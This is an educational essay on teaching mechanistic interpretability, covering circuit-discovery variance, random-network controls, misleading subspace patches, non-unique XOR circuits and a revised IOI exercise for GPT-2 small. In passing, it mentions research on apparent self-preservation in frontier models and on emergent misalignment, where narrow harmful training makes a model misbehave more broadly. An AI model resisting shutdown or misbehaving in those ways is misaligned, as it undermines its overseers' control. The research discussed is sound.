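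Students could instead start by collecting 50 places in ordinary web pages where GPT-2 small confidently predicts a name. They would sort these by the information each prediction needs and count how many resemble the IOI template. If only three do, the IOI circuit can explain only a small part of how the model predicts names.

### One template, one seed

A typical notebook supplies one template and one trained model. Rai and colleagues show that a result can generalise badly even within one task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first entity in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that entity, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

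*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for different templates of the same task overlap very little. It suggests that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since someone can always write another template.

However, low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran the ACDC search three times for each combination of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped on the others. In every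 model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation comes from the search. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests separated the two mechanisms. The result depends on keeping only the exact connections in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection from the chosen components made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate and hid the pattern.

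Students should compare circuits by testing each one on the others' prompts. In one version, each student in a class gets a different indirect object identification (IOI) template and runs the circuit search three times on different samples. The class then tests every circuit on held-out prompts from every template. If a circuit fails on other templates, that is evidence of a different mechanism. Disagreement among one student's three runs shows how much of the difference between circuits is noise.

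### Patterns, labels and dead salmon

Exercise designers like to end a section with a satisfying plot, and Neuronpedia shows a suggested label for each latent. Students can easily mistake either for an explanation. A simple corrective is to show them the attention patterns of a model's ten highest-scoring induction heads and ask which heads raise the right token's logit. Two of the ten lowered it in the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues tested, but most students will probably say that all ten raise it.

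A method can even produce a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once. With 1,000 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will come out positive by chance.

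Heap and colleagues found readable autoencoder latents in random transformers. Korznikov and colleagues got similarly good scores after randomising part of the autoencoder instead. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove these results, because the scores are far above chance. Students need to compare their own scores with scores from random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Apply the whole method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies, then compute

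$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies and no equal score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy does as well, $p$ rises to 0.095.

The test changes how we should read some familiar probe results. Probes trained to detect whether a film review was positive easily beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. In probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

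Another experiment used a linear probe to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's representations. The probe explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added spatial information, but much of the information the probe used was present before the first layer.

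As with SAEs, a probe's high score on a random network can reflect only which words are in the text. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Students can add such a control to almost any probing notebook, and some controls, such as shuffled labels, need no new network. They can explore first and run the control once they have a claim to check.

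### A patch that creates its own pathway

Interventions usually give stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patches that replace only an activation's component along one direction.

Suppose an MLP layer has an activation with two entries, $(h_1, h_2)$. The first is 1 when Mary comes first in the prompt and −1 when John does, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, though it would change the answer if it took another value. The layer therefore doesn't contribute to the model's answer.

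To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, compute

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Let $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (-1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The dot products of $h_A$ and $h_B$ with $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$ to $h_B$, which gives $(0, 1)$.

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | What later layers read |
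|---|---|---|
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both entries | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $v$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch changes the answer. It moves a difference from an entry that nothing uses to one that normally stays constant. The student may conclude that the layer stores the order of the names along $v$, although the patch itself created the pathway. Testing on held-out prompts wouldn't expose the mistake, because the patch has the same effect on every such pair.

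Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the rest of the model. In the table, 100% means the patch closes the gap between the two names' logits on average.

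| Patch | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its invisible part | 13.5% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its invisible part | 127.5% |

The residual-stream direction passes the check, but the MLP direction mostly fails it. Students can reproduce both comparisons by patching the whole component and then removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read.

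Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the model really uses may have a part that those layers ignore. They show this with a toy network from Makelov et al., which turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third entry obviously carries the signal, but when they removed the ignored part of its direction, only 20% of the patch's effect remained.

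That 20% depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch. If it is, that part has the full effect, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction in this network, which supports the reply's main point. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in the toy network.

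The two sides also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. The reply treats this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without changing the top prediction on its own. Both sides expect such directions to be common. Whatever they are called, a student who finds one in a component that has no effect when patched as a whole needs more evidence before claiming that the model stores a variable there.

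### Eighty-five circuits

An exercise with a published answer naturally ends when the student's circuit matches that answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* what a student may miss by stopping there. They studied a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every candidate explanation.

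A search of the network yielded 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. Searching in the other direction, from candidate algorithms to places in the network that matched them, yielded 159 perfect mappings. The counts grew with the size of the network.

Some of this is unsurprising, because different procedures can compute XOR. "Either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers on all four possible inputs. Only evidence from inside the network can show which one it uses, and the usual tests may not be enough.

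*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example that students can work through on paper. Two nodes, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a student sets everything outside the circuit to 0, then A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the network. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. If the student instead sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the pair passes all three tests.

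A good exercise would continue after students find a circuit that passes their tests. They would look for a second circuit that also passes, then for an intervention on which the two give different results. If they can't find such an intervention, they would report both circuits.

An explanation may not have to be unique to be useful. Any of the 85 circuits predicts the XOR network's ordinary outputs, though different circuits could lead a researcher to change different neurons. Results from such tiny networks may also not carry over directly to larger models. In Pythia, Makou and colleagues found many circuits that seemed to be versions of the same computation, which is less troubling than finding many incompatible algorithms.

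### Trying a prompt first

GPT-2 small can't follow instructions well, so students who work only with it have little reason to ask a model questions. The notebooks also teach particular tools and seldom cover whether a simpler one would have worked. Nanda recalls a project on apparent self-preservation in frontier models that began with simple tests of behaviour, without looking inside the models, and never needed anything more elaborate. The SAE classifiers that lost to logistic regression also show why simple baselines matter.

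To correct this, a teacher could give students an open chat model with one odd behaviour and let them use only prompts for the first hour. The students write down their best explanation and how confident they are in it. They then examine the model's internals and must report what this added to their explanation, which for some behaviours will be nothing.

### Learning to be wrong cheaply

Small models are also the easiest place to learn how to disprove an idea. In an afternoon, a student can run the modular-addition network on all 12,769 inputs, train several more copies and check a prediction. The XOR result was possible only because the network was so small, and the two-entry example takes five minutes with a pencil. The bad habits come mainly from exercises that end as soon as the expected result appears, which a teacher can fix while keeping the same model.

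Some courses already teach students to question and recheck their results. ARENA's 2026 material on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to misbehave more widely, gives students a failed steering experiment and asks them to find out why it failed. Northeastern University has its students repeat their experiments in week 8 and run "scale or diversity experiments" in weeks 9 and 10. These checks won't catch every error, since a method can give misleading results on several models as well as on one.

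Random controls catch a different mistake, which is crediting a steering vector's direction with an effect that other directions also produce. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, which seemed to depend on a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that a random vector did just as well, because it was large enough to disrupt the model. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* similarly reports that orthogonal perturbations worked nearly as well as the intended interventions. Any steering exercise should therefore include random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

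It takes almost no effort to hold out prompts and write down predictions. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and kept 200 for testing. Nanda recommends noting informally which claims came before the results, because it is easy to explain a result afterwards.

### The IOI exercise, rewritten

In the usual version, students patch attention heads in GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and compare their results with the published circuit. The version below uses the same model and code.

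1. Run 200 ordinary prompts before looking inside the model. Write down at least two rules that fit the answers, such as "cross out the repeated name" and "say the name that wasn't mentioned last".
2. Predict what each rule implies when an extra sentence or two mentions Mary again. State which results would count against it. The teacher keeps these prompts until step 4.
3. Find a circuit on half the templates and test it on the other half. Compare it with 20 random sets of heads of the same size.
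4. Run the model and the circuit on the teacher's prompts, and compare both with the predictions.
5. Explain any disagreement, and propose an intervention that could prove the explanation wrong.
6. Repeat the main test on Pythia-160M. Then write one sentence saying which models and prompts the conclusion covers.

The teacher can use published results for comparison. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

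| Mentions of Mary | Cross out repeated names | Name not mentioned last | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mary | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | No answer | Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | No answer, or John if only the most repeated name goes | Mary | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The first rule fails because the model still prefers Mary. The second predicts the right name but doesn't explain why the model's preference weakens. The circuit's preference hardly weakens, and its logit difference ends up more than 2.5 times the model's, so the circuit no longer describes what the model does.

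Students who reach step 5 should look at how they tested the circuit, because the test itself steers the circuit away from "John". It replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John", so this replacement erases the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

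When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some extra connections from the added words. A student who predicted that the new circuits would use entirely different heads was wrong, but should still get full marks for a clear prediction and a fair test.
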